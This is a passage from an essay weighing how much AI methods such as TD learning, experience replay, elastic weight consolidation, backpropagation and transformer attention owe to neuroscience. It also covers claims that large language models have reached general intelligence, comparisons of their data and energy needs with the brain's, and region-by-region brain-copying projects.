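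Hassabis and colleagues describe the development of temporal-difference (TD) learning as "inextricably intertwined" with research on animal conditioning. Gershman thinks the conditioning data inspired it only weakly. Sutton and Barto published accounts of conditioning in 1981 and 1990 that covered largely the same experiments, but only the 1990 account used TD learning. Gershman would have expected the algorithm in 1981 if the experiments had been a powerful source of inspiration. He argues that Sutton and Barto first had to clarify the engineering problem, and that the solution then helped them explain the animals' behavior.

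This test is a little harsh, since the experiments might have been necessary but not enough. But other evidence suggests that engineers could have managed without them. In 1959 Arthur Samuel described a draughts program that adjusted its score for a position towards its score for positions a few moves later. This method is close to TD learning, and Samuel didn't link it to research on animal learning.

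The best-known link between TD learning and the brain came later. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded the activity of monkey neurons that release the chemical dopamine. Suppose a drink of juice is worth 1. When the juice was a surprise, the prediction error was 1 − 0 = 1, and the neurons fired in a burst. Once a monkey had learned that a signal predicted the juice, the error on delivery was 1 − 1 = 0, and the neurons responded to the signal but not to the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, the error was 0 − 1 = −1, and the neurons fired below their normal rate. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained these results with TD learning.

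The match is impressive, and the 2017 paper recommends using this kind of confirmation to guide budgets. But Gerald Tesauro had already used TD learning to build an expert backgammon program by then, so engineers had a good reason to invest in it without the monkey experiments. Neuroscientists have also continued to borrow ideas from AI. In 2020, researchers from DeepMind and Harvard used a newer variant of the algorithm to predict that some dopamine neurons would encode more optimistic reward predictions than others, and found this in mice.

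TD learning remains standard for teaching machines to play games and control robots. It is less clear whether the strongest language models need it, partly because few laboratories publish their training methods. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, released in 2025, without using TD learning, by comparing the scores of several complete answers to the same question.

### Experience replay

In 2015 DeepMind published the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Consecutive moments in a game are very similar, and a network that learns from them in order can get good at the current situation while forgetting how to handle others. DQN therefore stored its past experiences and trained on random samples of them, a technique called experience replay.

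Hassabis and colleagues say that a theory of memory directly inspired DQN's replay of stored experiences. In the theory, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records an event after a single exposure, then replays it during sleep and rest so that the neocortex can learn from it gradually. The researchers call DQN's store of experiences "a very primitive hippocampus".

But Long-Ji Lin, a robotics researcher, had described experience replay under that name in 1992, three years before James McClelland and colleagues published the best-known version of the theory. Lin used replay because learning from an experience only once is wasteful when experience can be rare or expensive, particularly if it involves damaging a robot. DeepMind's first paper on playing Atari, in 2013, credited the technique to Lin and cited no neuroscience for it. The 2015 paper, which Hassabis and Kumaran had joined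 as co-authors, called the technique biologically inspired and cited research on the hippocampus as well as Lin.

The theory also drew partly on AI research. Hassabis and colleagues acknowledge that its proponents wanted to solve catastrophic forgetting, a known problem in which an artificial network loses what it learned from one task when it learns another. Engineers' experience with networks therefore helped neuroscientists understand the hippocampus. DeepMind later credited the hippocampus with inspiring a method that a roboticist had already published.

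Replay certainly mattered to DQN. Volodymyr Mnih and the rest of the team removed it and trained the network again on five games, leaving its other main stabilising technique in place:

| Game | Score with replay | Score without replay |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 316.8 | 10.2 |
| Enduro | 1,006.3 | 141.9 |
| River Raid | 7,446.6 | 2,867.7 |
| Seaquest | 2,894.4 | 1,003.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,088.9 | 373.2 |

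The scores fell by a factor of about 2.6 to 31. This is good evidence that replay helps, but it isn't evidence of where the idea came from, since the network would have scored the same whatever the source. Engineers also had a simple precedent for replay, because when they train on a fixed collection of examples, they routinely shuffle it for much the same reason.

A later version of DQN most often replayed the events it had predicted worst. Hassabis and colleagues see this as another parallel with the brain, because the hippocampus seems to favour replaying events that led to large rewards. The resemblance is looser than they suggest, since the events DQN favoured could have turned out either better or worse than predicted.

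### Elastic weight consolidation

There is a much stronger case that DeepMind's more direct attempt to prevent catastrophic forgetting came from studying the brain. When mice learn a task, some of their synapses grow and stay enlarged for months, even as the mice learn other things. If researchers reverse the growth, the mice forget the task. Theorists had also proposed that synapses could protect old memories by becoming harder to change.

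In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues used this idea in elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Suppose a network has learned task A, which left each weight i at the value θ*_i, and now has to learn task B. EWC trains it to minimise

L_B(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²,

where L_B(θ) is the network's error on task B, F_i is an estimate of how much task A depends on weight i, and λ determines how much the old task matters. The penalty works like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the important ones. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.5 adds a penalty of 1.25 if F_i = 10, but only 0.0125 if F_i = 0.1. The network therefore learns task B mostly by changing weights that task A hardly uses.

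Here the findings came first, and the designers used them. But a statistician could have reached the same formula by treating the results of task A as prior knowledge about the weights, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues also justified it that way.

Hassabis and colleagues wrote that EWC lets networks keep learning "at large scale", but later results were disappointing. In 2019 Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias taught networks the ten handwritten digits two at a time. With EWC, a network classified over 98% of digits correctly when told which pair each came from, but only about 20% when it had to choose among all ten. That was no better than a network with no protection against forgetting, while methods that replayed real or artificial examples of the old digits got over 90%. Researchers on continual learning now use EWC mostly as a baseline for newer methods. Developers who train a language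 model further can often limit forgetting by mixing in some of the old data, which is closer to replay than to EWC.

### Backpropagation

EWC has perhaps the clearest debt to neuroscience of these methods, and it is also the least important. Backpropagation, which trains nearly all modern networks, has no clear source in the brain. It applies the chain rule of calculus, and control engineers used similar calculations in the 1960s to plan the paths of rockets. Paul Werbos proposed it for neural networks in the 1970s. (He later said that he got the idea from Freud's theory of psychic energy, which is not quite neuroscience.)

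Neuroscientists have long doubted that the brain could use backpropagation. Suppose a signal of 1 passes through two connections in a row, with weights 2 and 3, so the output is 6. If the right answer was 5, the error is 1. Changing the first weight changes the output by three times as much, because the second connection multiplies the change by 3. So to correct the first weight, the network has to send the error backwards and multiply it by the second weight. But a synapse carries signals mainly in one direction, and nobody knows of a general way for information about the strengths of later synapses to reach a neuron earlier in the chain. Francis Crick raised this kind of objection in 1989.

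According to Science and Culture's *What Makes a Mind?* (2026), Gaurav Suri and McClelland still hold in their 2025 book, *The Emergent Mind*, that the brain can't use the learning method behind modern AI, presumably backpropagation. Others think the brain might use an approximation. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that some networks can still learn when the error is sent back through fixed random weights, without using the network's actual weights. But they and others started with the engineers' algorithm and looked for a version of it in the brain, rather than getting an algorithm from studying the brain.

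The people who made backpropagation popular were interested in the brain. Hassabis and colleagues note that neuroscientists and cognitive scientists were the first to appreciate what it implied for intelligence, in the 1980s. This group, which included McClelland and Hinton, wanted to explain thought as the interaction of many simple units, when most AI researchers were writing programs that manipulated symbols. Their interest in the brain gave them a reason to work on networks, which they then needed a way to train, so it influenced their choice of problem more than the solution.

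### Zador and Gershman on the value of neuroscience

In 2023 Anthony Zador and colleagues, including Botvinick from the 2017 paper, wrote that neuroscience has "long been an essential driver of progress" in AI. They called for more basic research in NeuroAI, the field that combines the two, and proposed an embodied Turing test, in which an artificial animal has to match the physical skills of a real one. For example, an artificial beaver might have to build a dam. In *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, an interview with Middlebrooks (2024), Zador called the exchange between the fields a "virtuous circle" and suggested that studying how brains develop might help engineers choose what to teach a network first.

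The claim that AI methods came from studying the brain is easiest to defend for neural networks as a whole. Huckins, in *The co-evolution of neuroscience and AI*, wrote that ChatGPT wouldn't exist without neuroscience, and quoted the neuroscientist Dan Yamins saying there is "no doubt" that neuroscience influenced the building of neural networks. Few people dispute this influence, because the first artificial neurons were explicitly models of real ones. Designers may not have needed many more details of the brain after that. The computer scientist Shimon Ullman called deep networks a "highly reductionist" model of the brain's circuits, so their success is also evidence that designers can leave out much of the brain's detail.

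*What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* concludes that the brain only loosely inspired AI researchers, and that ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. Gershman argues that nobody can find the principle behind recordings of neurons just by looking at them. Neuroscientists interpret their data with theories from other fields, such as information theory, which came from communications engineering. An AI designer therefore already needs a theory of the computation to decide which details of the brain to copy. Brooks complained of a similar circularity in 2012.

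Hubel and Wiesel's work is a partial counterexample. They discovered by accident that neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, when the edge of a glass slide cast a moving line on the screen in front of a cat. They had no theory that led them to look for this. So an observation can suggest a new idea, but Fukushima still had to decide how to use this observation, and he ignored most of what Hubel and Wiesel had reported.

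Gershman recommends looking for convergence instead, much as the 2017 paper recommended using the brain to check algorithms that engineers already have. He thinks a match between an algorithm and the brain is a good clue for building human-like intelligence, but a weaker guide than inspiration was supposed to be. He also says that convergence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good algorithm. Requiring a match could go badly wrong. A funder in 1990 who supported only algorithms with a match in the brain would have dropped backpropagation, which has turned out to be more useful than any of the methods with a stronger basis in biology.

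He does think studying the brain can help when engineers want something it is particularly good at, such as saving energy. When Harvard set up the Kempner Institute to study natural and artificial intelligence, he suggested limiting the power for its computing to the wattage of a light bulb, but the directors didn't adopt the idea.

*Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience*, an article in The Algorithmic Bridge, quotes a NeuroAI paper's reply to the old point that aeroplanes don't flap their wings. The reply is that aeronautical engineers aren't trying to achieve "bird-level" flight, whereas AI researchers are trying to match human intelligence. The article adds that the Wright brothers did study birds. But the goal of matching human abilities doesn't tell a designer which mechanism to use. Engineers who wanted an aircraft to land on a branch as birds do might learn a lot from feathers, or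 they might build a drone with four propellers.

The usual list of borrowings also leaves out the ones that led nowhere, so it can't show how often borrowing works. For example, Hassabis and colleagues were enthusiastic about the differentiable neural computer, which had a separate memory modelled on theories of human working memory and could find the shortest route on an underground map. As far as outsiders know, developers of leading models haven't adopted the design. It can also be doubtful whether a successful method came from studying the brain. Hassabis and colleagues attribute dropout, which makes networks more reliable by switching off random units during training, to the irregular firing of neurons. But in 2014 dropout's inventors gave a theory about the evolutionary role of sex as one of their motivations.

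### Assessments from 2025 and 2026

Recent assessments mostly agree that AI has moved away from the brain but disagree about whether it should return. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) opens by suggesting that the brain's variety of cells and complex networks could show how to improve AI. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* predicts that neuroscience and AI will diverge, partly because digital computers allow a much richer range of mathematical operations than neurons do.

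In October 2026 the same magazine interviewed David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has spent nearly twenty years in industry, first at Google Brain and then at Meta Reality Labs, and who also has a post at Stanford. In *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), the editors of The Transmitter wrote that neuroscience and AI are diverging. They suggested that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and that AI researchers may still learn from neuroscience in the long term.

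The neuroscientist Renato Duarte tried to measure the exchange between neuroscience and AI by analysing which papers in each field cite the other. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), he reported that the connection is growing but narrow. Neuroscientists mostly take tools from AI, while much of what AI researchers take from neuroscience is classical concepts. He thinks the machinery and operating principles behind AI's recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little". He still wants to widen the connection, because the brain remains the only known system with general intelligence and is more efficient and flexible than any machine.

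Two commentaries on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page give neuroscience more credit. One argues that citations may underestimate its influence, and that historians could instead trace the people who carried ideas between the fields. That approach would include the group around McClelland and Hinton, whose interest in the brain affected what they worked on. The other points out that many design choices in current AI tools resemble supposed properties of the brain. But engineers can arrive at similar designs without drawing on neuroscience, as Lin apparently did with replay.

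Citations can also overstate neuroscience's influence. DeepMind's Atari papers of 2013 and 2015 used the same replay technique, but only the 2015 paper cited research on the hippocampus, so counting citations would credit neuroscience with a contribution to only one of them.

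## Large language models and how far they depart from the brain

Large language models are the best test so far of whether a search for general intelligence has to stay close to the brain's design. They can do more of what people do than any earlier machine, and Hassabis said in February 2026 that they had turned out to be very different from brains. If they reach general intelligence, designers can build it without copying the brain's mechanism. It is harder to say what their success implies about how rare general intelligence is among possible designs, because they learn from text that human brains produced.

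A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. They then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. To write, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text and repeats.

### How attention works

Most leading language models use the transformer, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. Its central step, attention, uses the other words in a text to interpret each word.

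Take the phrase "muddy river bank", in which "bank" could have to do with money or with water. For each word, the network calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what information would help to interpret the word, the key describes what information the word can supply to others, and the value is that information. Real models use longer lists whose numbers rarely have a simple meaning. But suppose each list has two numbers, and that in the values the first stands for money and the second for water. If the query for "bank" is (1, 2), the calculation goes as follows:

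| Word | Key | Match with the query | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| muddy | (1, 0) | 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1 | 0.097 | (0, 2) |
| river | (0, 2) | 1 × 0 + 2 × 2 = 4 | 0.807 | (0, 10) |
| bank | (−1, 1) | 1 × (−1) + 2 × 1 = 1 | 0.097 | (5, 5) |

To get the weights, the network divides each match by √2 (because a key has two numbers), raises e to the result, and scales the three answers so that they add up to 1. It then multiplies each value by its weight and adds them up, which gives about (0.5, 8.7). The network adds this to its existing description of "bank", which now has much more to do with water than with money. For all the words at once, the formula is

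Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V,

where Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the step that turns matches into weights.

The network learns that rivers have banks as backpropagation gradually adjusts the numbers that produce the queries, keys and values to improve its predictions. The original transformer ran eight attention calculations in parallel in each attention layer, and used six layers to read a sentence and another six to write the translation.

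Vaswani and colleagues justified this design on computational grounds and didn't appeal to the brain. Earlier translation networks were mostly recurrent. They read a sentence one word at a time, so information from the first word had to pass through 49 steps to reach the fiftieth. Attention connects the two words directly, and a chip can process all 50 at once. For n words, each represented by a list of d numbers, an attention layer takes roughly n²d operations and a recurrent layer nd². With 50 words and 512 numbers per word, that is 1.3 million operations for attention and 13 million for recurrence. The transformer scored 28.4 on a standard measure of English-to-German translation, compared with 26.36 for the best earlier system, and used less than a third of the training computation.

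The design also needs computation and memory that a brain could hardly supply. For a text of 100,000 words, attention takes about 195 times as many operations as the recurrent layer, because the network compares every word with every other. The network also keeps a separate record of each word, whereas a person reading a novel keeps no such record of the earlier pages.

### Whether attention came from neuroscience

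In 2017 Hassabis and colleagues listed attention among the ideas AI had taken from neuroscience. They had a good case for some image-recognition networks, which look at one part of a picture at a time, much as the eye does, but the attention in language models came from work on machine translation.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) developed attention in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* because existing translation networks did badly on long sentences. Those networks compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers, which presumably couldn't hold everything, and wrote the translation from that list. The new network kept a list for every source word and took a new weighted average of these lists before writing each word of the translation. When the researchers trained both networks on sentences of up to 50 words, the new one scored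 26.75 on English-to-French translation and the old one scored 17.82.

Two of the inventors later described the idea's origin in Turing Post's *What Is the Attention Mechanism?* Dzmitry Bahdanau remembered looking back and forth between the two texts during translation exercises at school. He had called the network RNNSearch, and Yoshua Bengio added the word "attention" in one of the last edits. Bengio knew of the earlier image networks and of work on attention in cognitive science and neuroscience, but said that his own insight became strong while he was working on translation. People translating a book from French to English look back at the page as they write, rather than reading the whole book first and translating it from memory.

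Turing Post concludes that cognitive science and neuroscience inspired the attention mechanism, but Bahdanau said that his laboratory arrived at the weighted average without any influence from earlier cognitive science papers. Both inventors were thinking about what translators do, which anyone can observe without studying neurons. The calculation had an engineering motive. Bengio explained that the network spreads its attention over all the words, instead of picking one, because backpropagation needs quantities that can change gradually.

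Attention, the most important component of today's strongest models, was inspired partly by watching people and drew very little on measurements of the brain. Engineers would probably have found it without that inspiration. Bahdanau thinks it was inevitable once graphics chips were fast enough, and Jürgen Schmidhuber had described a closely related method in the early 1990s.

### Sutton's Bitter Lesson

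Richard Sutton, who helped invent temporal-difference learning, thinks AI researchers have generally been wrong to model their systems on human thought. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that methods that can use ever more computation have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. In chess, programs that relied on massive search beat programs built around a human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In the 1970s, some speech recognition researchers built in what they knew about words and the human vocal tract, but statistical methods did better.

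Richard Sutton argued in "The Bitter Lesson" that, because computation keeps getting cheaper, building human knowledge into AI systems helps at first but later gets in the way of methods that could use the extra computation. He concluded that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run".

Sutton's objection is to copying researchers' theories about the contents of human minds. It is much weaker against copying how brains learn. Sutton wanted "agents that can discover like we can", and studying brains might help someone build them. He named convolution, which was partly inspired by recordings from the visual cortex of cats, as one of the few built-in ideas that modern vision networks had kept.

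Cheaper computation can still make neuroscience a worse investment. In the earlier example with invented costs, an ordinary search took 1,000 trials at $1 million each, and a search near the brain took 100 trials at $4 million each. Suppose computing accounts for $1 million of every trial, and neuroscience experiments account for the other $3 million of each trial near the brain. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the ordinary search costs $100 million (1,000 × $0.1 million) and the search near the brain costs $310 million (100 × $3.1 million). The search near the brain is then the more expensive one, although its success rate hasn't changed.

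Sutton doesn't see language models as a triumph of the Bitter Lesson, though many people do because developers improved them largely by adding computation. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the models also build in a lot of human knowledge, and that systems that learn from experience will probably replace them. He said that the models copy people, who understand the world, without understanding it themselves. In his view, they have no goal, so for them there is no right or wrong thing to say, and they don't change when something unexpected happens.

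Patel answered that imitation gives a model a useful starting point, because the model can then get some problems right and developers can train it on whether its answers worked. He added that models had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so they seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a machine can calculate the consequences of assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world.

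Sutton's own proposal is closer to the brain than language models are. He thinks that all animals learn by prediction and by trial and error, and that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel objected that squirrels don't build semiconductors. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so people have to start by imitating their elders. Sutton accepted this but considered imitation a small addition to basic animal learning. Although he is well known for criticising human-centred AI, his view gives engineers a reason to study animals if he is right.

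### What the strongest models can do

The criticism that language models can't work out what to do in a new situation has become harder to defend. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026, at a cost of $26,000.

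The foundation also recorded a score of 99.9% for the same model with a different harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. This harness preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, while the standard one carries forward only the notes the model saves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it kept its reasoning and compressed older material.

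The lower score is fairer for comparing different companies' models, since all the models use the same harness, but the higher score is better evidence of what Astra can do. Both scores came from the same weights, so the gap shows how much a model's ability to learn a new game depends on the record it keeps of its own attempts.

Astra's other results vary more. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from an organisation for AGI researchers, lists 97.6% on the hardest tier of a test of research-level mathematics, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Astra has since lost the overall lead, at least by one measure. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to lead the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 65 points.

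### Whether AGI has arrived

After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people may look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and that he thought "we're there". AGI Society noted that neither gave a definition or a test, and that researchers have never agreed on one.

The society therefore compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed, from Turing's imitation game onwards. For some of these tests, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence. It also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. For example, OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, but a more capable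 internal model had produced it, and Astra had only helped to check it.

ARC Prize cautions that a near-perfect score on its games isn't proof of AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, answered Huang with a stricter test he had designed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, in which a system has to complete eight of ten very different tasks. Astra also may not meet OpenAI's own standard, which concerns economically valuable work. EconoTimes (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of such work.

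LeCun, who also disputes that people are generally intelligent, expects that language models will never match them. He said the models have succeeded "because language is easy" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He argued that acting in the physical world requires a model that predicts the consequences of actions, which his new company hopes to train on video. He cited the lack of domestic robots as evidence. Robots have made some progress since then. PYMNTS reported that one of Google's systems sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, though this is a much narrower task than running a household.

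In January 2026, Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" AGI and put it five to ten years away. Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reports that by October he expected it within two to three years, but doesn't mention any particular discovery that changed his mind. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* attributes part of his confidence to progress with agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. According to the same article, the remaining problems he listed in an April interview include continuous learning, memory, reasoning and consistency.

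Brains can do everything on that list, as Hassabis's definition of AGI guarantees, so the list alone is not a reason to go back to studying them. It leaves open whether engineers should get these abilities by using the brain's methods or others. In Kantrowitz's *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, an interview from Davos, Hassabis said that closing gaps like these would probably take one or two big breakthroughs, but he rejected LeCun's view that large models are a dead end.

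### A working design a long way from the brain

If Brockman is right, or will be in a few years, there are at least two kinds of general intelligence, and they work very differently. A transformer compares every word with every other, learns by backpropagation and keeps an exact record of what it has read. The 2017 argument treated the brain as the obvious place to search because it was the only known success. A second success, with a design far from the brain's, would give anyone who expects working designs to cluster two places to search. Engineers can inspect every weight of the artificial one.

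There is also some evidence that the artificial region is fairly wide. Xu and colleagues compared small models that used different alternatives to standard attention. The models had nearly the same average scores, so the exact architecture may not matter much.

None of this measures the density of working designs. Researchers have tried designs for thinking machines since the 1950s, but nobody has counted the failures. A second success would show that working designs exist outside the region around the brain, but their density could still be tiny.

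If the models have only come close to the full range of human abilities, the argument is weaker. A design can score highly and still have no path to the rest, much as the design of a crow's brain might not extend to a human's. LeCun thinks large language models are such a design, and complains that everyone in Silicon Valley is working on the same approach.

### Human text as indirect imitation

The other interpretation of this success is that engineers did copy the brain, by training a network to imitate text that people wrote. To predict the next word of a proof or an apology, the network often has to make some of the same distinctions the writer made. In terms of Marr's levels, the text provides millions of examples of what the brain achieves, but the network's algorithm and physical implementation can differ from the brain's. The designers therefore didn't need to know how the brain works.

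This also helps explain why the search was feasible. Text provides detailed feedback, like being told which bits of the secret string are wrong, because training compares each prediction with the word that came next. An engineer on a planet without writing would face the same search space, with the same density of working designs, but would lack this feedback, as evolution did.

A model trained to imitate people may still learn to do things that people can't yet do. It learns from millions of writers, and developers can then reward it for right answers instead of familiar ones. If mathematicians accept OpenAI's proposed solution to the fluid-flow problem, the model will have produced a proof it couldn't have copied from people, although it probably learned most of its mathematics from them.

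To tell which of the two readings is right, someone would have to build a comparable system without training it on human text. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go without studying human games, but those games have exact rules and clear results. No published system has reached broad human abilities this way. The strongest evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that a machine can have many human abilities with a mechanism unlike the brain's if it has an enormous record of human behaviour to learn from.

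Hassabis has proposed a milder test. According to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), researchers would train a system only on knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) instead gives the cut-off as 1901 and the target as Einstein's discoveries of 1905. A pass would show that a system can go well beyond the ideas in its training text, but that system would still have started from human text. A system might also fail only because too little text survives from before 1911 to train a strong model.

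### Whether the models resemble brains inside

A language model could still end up resembling a brain even if nobody designed it to. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with recordings of brain activity from people reading or listening to language. They gave each model the same sentences, fitted a formula to predict the activity at each recorded location in the brain from the model's internal activations, and tested the formula on sentences they had held back. On some recordings, the best models predicted nearly all of the variation that wasn't noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting brain activity.

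This evidence of convergence is weaker than it sounds, because a model can score well for the wrong reasons. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined three recordings that researchers often use for this purpose. Brain signals drift slowly, so two sentences that a person reads close together produce similar activity whatever they mean. If researchers shuffle the sentences before choosing which to hold back for testing, a formula can predict the activity well just from when each sentence was read. With shuffled sentences, a trivial predictor containing only this timing information beat the language models. The similarity that remains after such corrections may be real, but it is much less than "nearly all".

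The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Minyoung Huh and colleagues in 2024, makes the broader claim that as networks get better, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. To test this, the researchers took about 1,000 captioned pictures. For each one, they found the ten pictures that a vision model treated as most similar and the ten captions that a language model treated as most similar, then counted how many items appeared in both sets. The overlap grew as the language models improved and reached 16%, compared with about 1% by chance. The researchers left open whether 16% is a lot.

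In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues argued that widely used measures of similarity give bigger networks higher scores even when the networks have nothing in common. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

If the hypothesis is right, good systems would converge on similar representations because they describe the same world. Designers would then get those representations without aiming for them, which weakens the case for searching near the brain. Similarity to brains is also hard to interpret in models that learn from text, because people chose the words and the categories behind them. A language model that groups whales with dogs may have learned that grouping from biology textbooks.

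### How much the models need to learn from

A child probably hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, about 270,000 times as many as the child hears.

LeCun has often argued that this comparison leaves out the senses. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If each of the two million fibres from the eyes carries about one byte per second, the child has received

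16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes,

and 36 trillion tokens at four bytes each come to 1.4 × 10^14. On this count the child and the model have had about the same amount of data. However, one moment of vision is nearly the same as the next, so most of those bytes contain little that is new. Children who are born blind also learn to talk, so vision can't account for the whole difference. Some of the rest may come from what the genome provides before birth.

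Whatever the explanation, brains show that language can be learned from a few million words a year, and they are the only systems known to do it. This is probably the best remaining reason to study how brains learn. The practical value of that research depends on how soon developers run out of useful text, which is the limit Sutton had in mind.

Training a large language model can take far more energy than a brain uses in decades, but a trained model may well use less energy than a person would to give a short answer. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for training its V3 model in 2024. At roughly one kilowatt per chip, including cooling, that is 2.8 million kilowatt-hours, or about 500 times what a brain uses in thirty years. But developers train a model once and then run many copies, while every person has to learn from the beginning. Google estimated in 2025 that a typical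 text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 43 seconds. Long tasks in which a model reasons for hours take far more energy.

### Learning after release

A person's brain changes with every conversation, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed once developers release it. The model can still use whatever is in its context window, the stretch of text it processes at one time. When text drops out of the window, the model loses that information unless other software has saved it. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that putting a user's data in the window isn't enough and that ideally the model itself would change over time, but he said nobody had solved this yet.

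Continuing to train a model on new conversations risks catastrophic forgetting, which replay and elastic weight consolidation were meant to prevent. It also makes the model harder to check, because people are no longer using the version that the developer tested. Larger context windows avoid both problems but need more computation. Hassabis would prefer to "just store the important things", which he says is what the brain does.

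That describes a result, and engineers are already pursuing it by other means. The compression that helped GPT-5.6 Sol with its puzzle games shortens the record of earlier moves without changing any weights. This was enough for six levels of a game, but nobody knows whether a shortened record could also replace what a person learns in ten years at a job.

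## Attempts to copy whole brains

A few groups have taken the advice to search near the brain much more literally than language model developers have. Some build separate software for each brain region, and others try to copy every cell and connection. A closer copy requires less understanding, since a perfect copy would work for the same reasons as the original, but it requires far more measurement.

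### A software module for each region

The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese non-profit, has promoted the region-by-region approach since 2015. Its reasoning is close to that of Hassabis and his colleagues. *The whole brain architecture approach* (Yamakawa, 2021) describes the vast number of ways to combine machine learning methods as an obstacle to AGI, and proposes "cutting down the design space to look more like a biological brain".

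The approach assumes that engineers can reproduce what the brain does by connecting learning modules that each have a well-defined job. Few people know both neuroscience and software engineering, so Yamakawa splits the work. Specialists turn findings about the brain into a specification, and programmers with little knowledge of neuroscience build from it.

The specification consists of two linked diagrams. One maps the anatomy, and its smallest unit is a group of neurons of the same type in the same place. Yamakawa argues that whole regions such as the hippocampus are too coarse a unit, and that modeling the chemistry inside neurons would make the software too complicated and expensive to run. The other diagram assigns each group a computational function and each signal a meaning.

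His main example is the basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain that help select actions. One group of neurons there becomes a component that estimates the value of each action. The neurons that release dopamine become a component that calculates the prediction error in temporal-difference learning, and the pathway that carries the dopamine becomes the variable that stores the error. A programmer can write these components without knowing anatomy.

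For most regions, nobody knows what the jobs are, so the team works by elimination:

1. Choose a region, map its anatomy and decide what it does overall.
2. List as many ways as possible of dividing that function among the region's groups of neurons.
3. Reject the divisions that conflict with findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development.

If a brain region has four groups of neurons and its function has four parts, there are 4! = 24 ways to match groups to parts. If only one group receives signals from outside the region and only one other sends signals out, their jobs are clear from the anatomy, which leaves two possible matches. Twenty such regions would allow 2^20, or about a million, possible designs for the whole brain, but engineers who could test each region separately would need at most 40 tests. They would first have to identify correctly what each region does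 overall, because a wrong guess would make every match in that region wrong.

By 2021 the initiative had a prototype database and a diagram of where in the brain animals may keep track of their own position. It had also used the method to interpret signals between regions of the neocortex, and researchers were working on eye movements and the hippocampus. These hypotheses and early models of parts of the brain don't yet show that searching the narrower space leads to a capable machine faster.

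Yamakawa also worries that software will become less like the brain as developers improve it, so he wants to score each program on how faithfully it follows the specification. That would keep the search close to brain-like designs, but it could penalise changes that make a program work better.

### Byrnes and Marblestone on learning and steering

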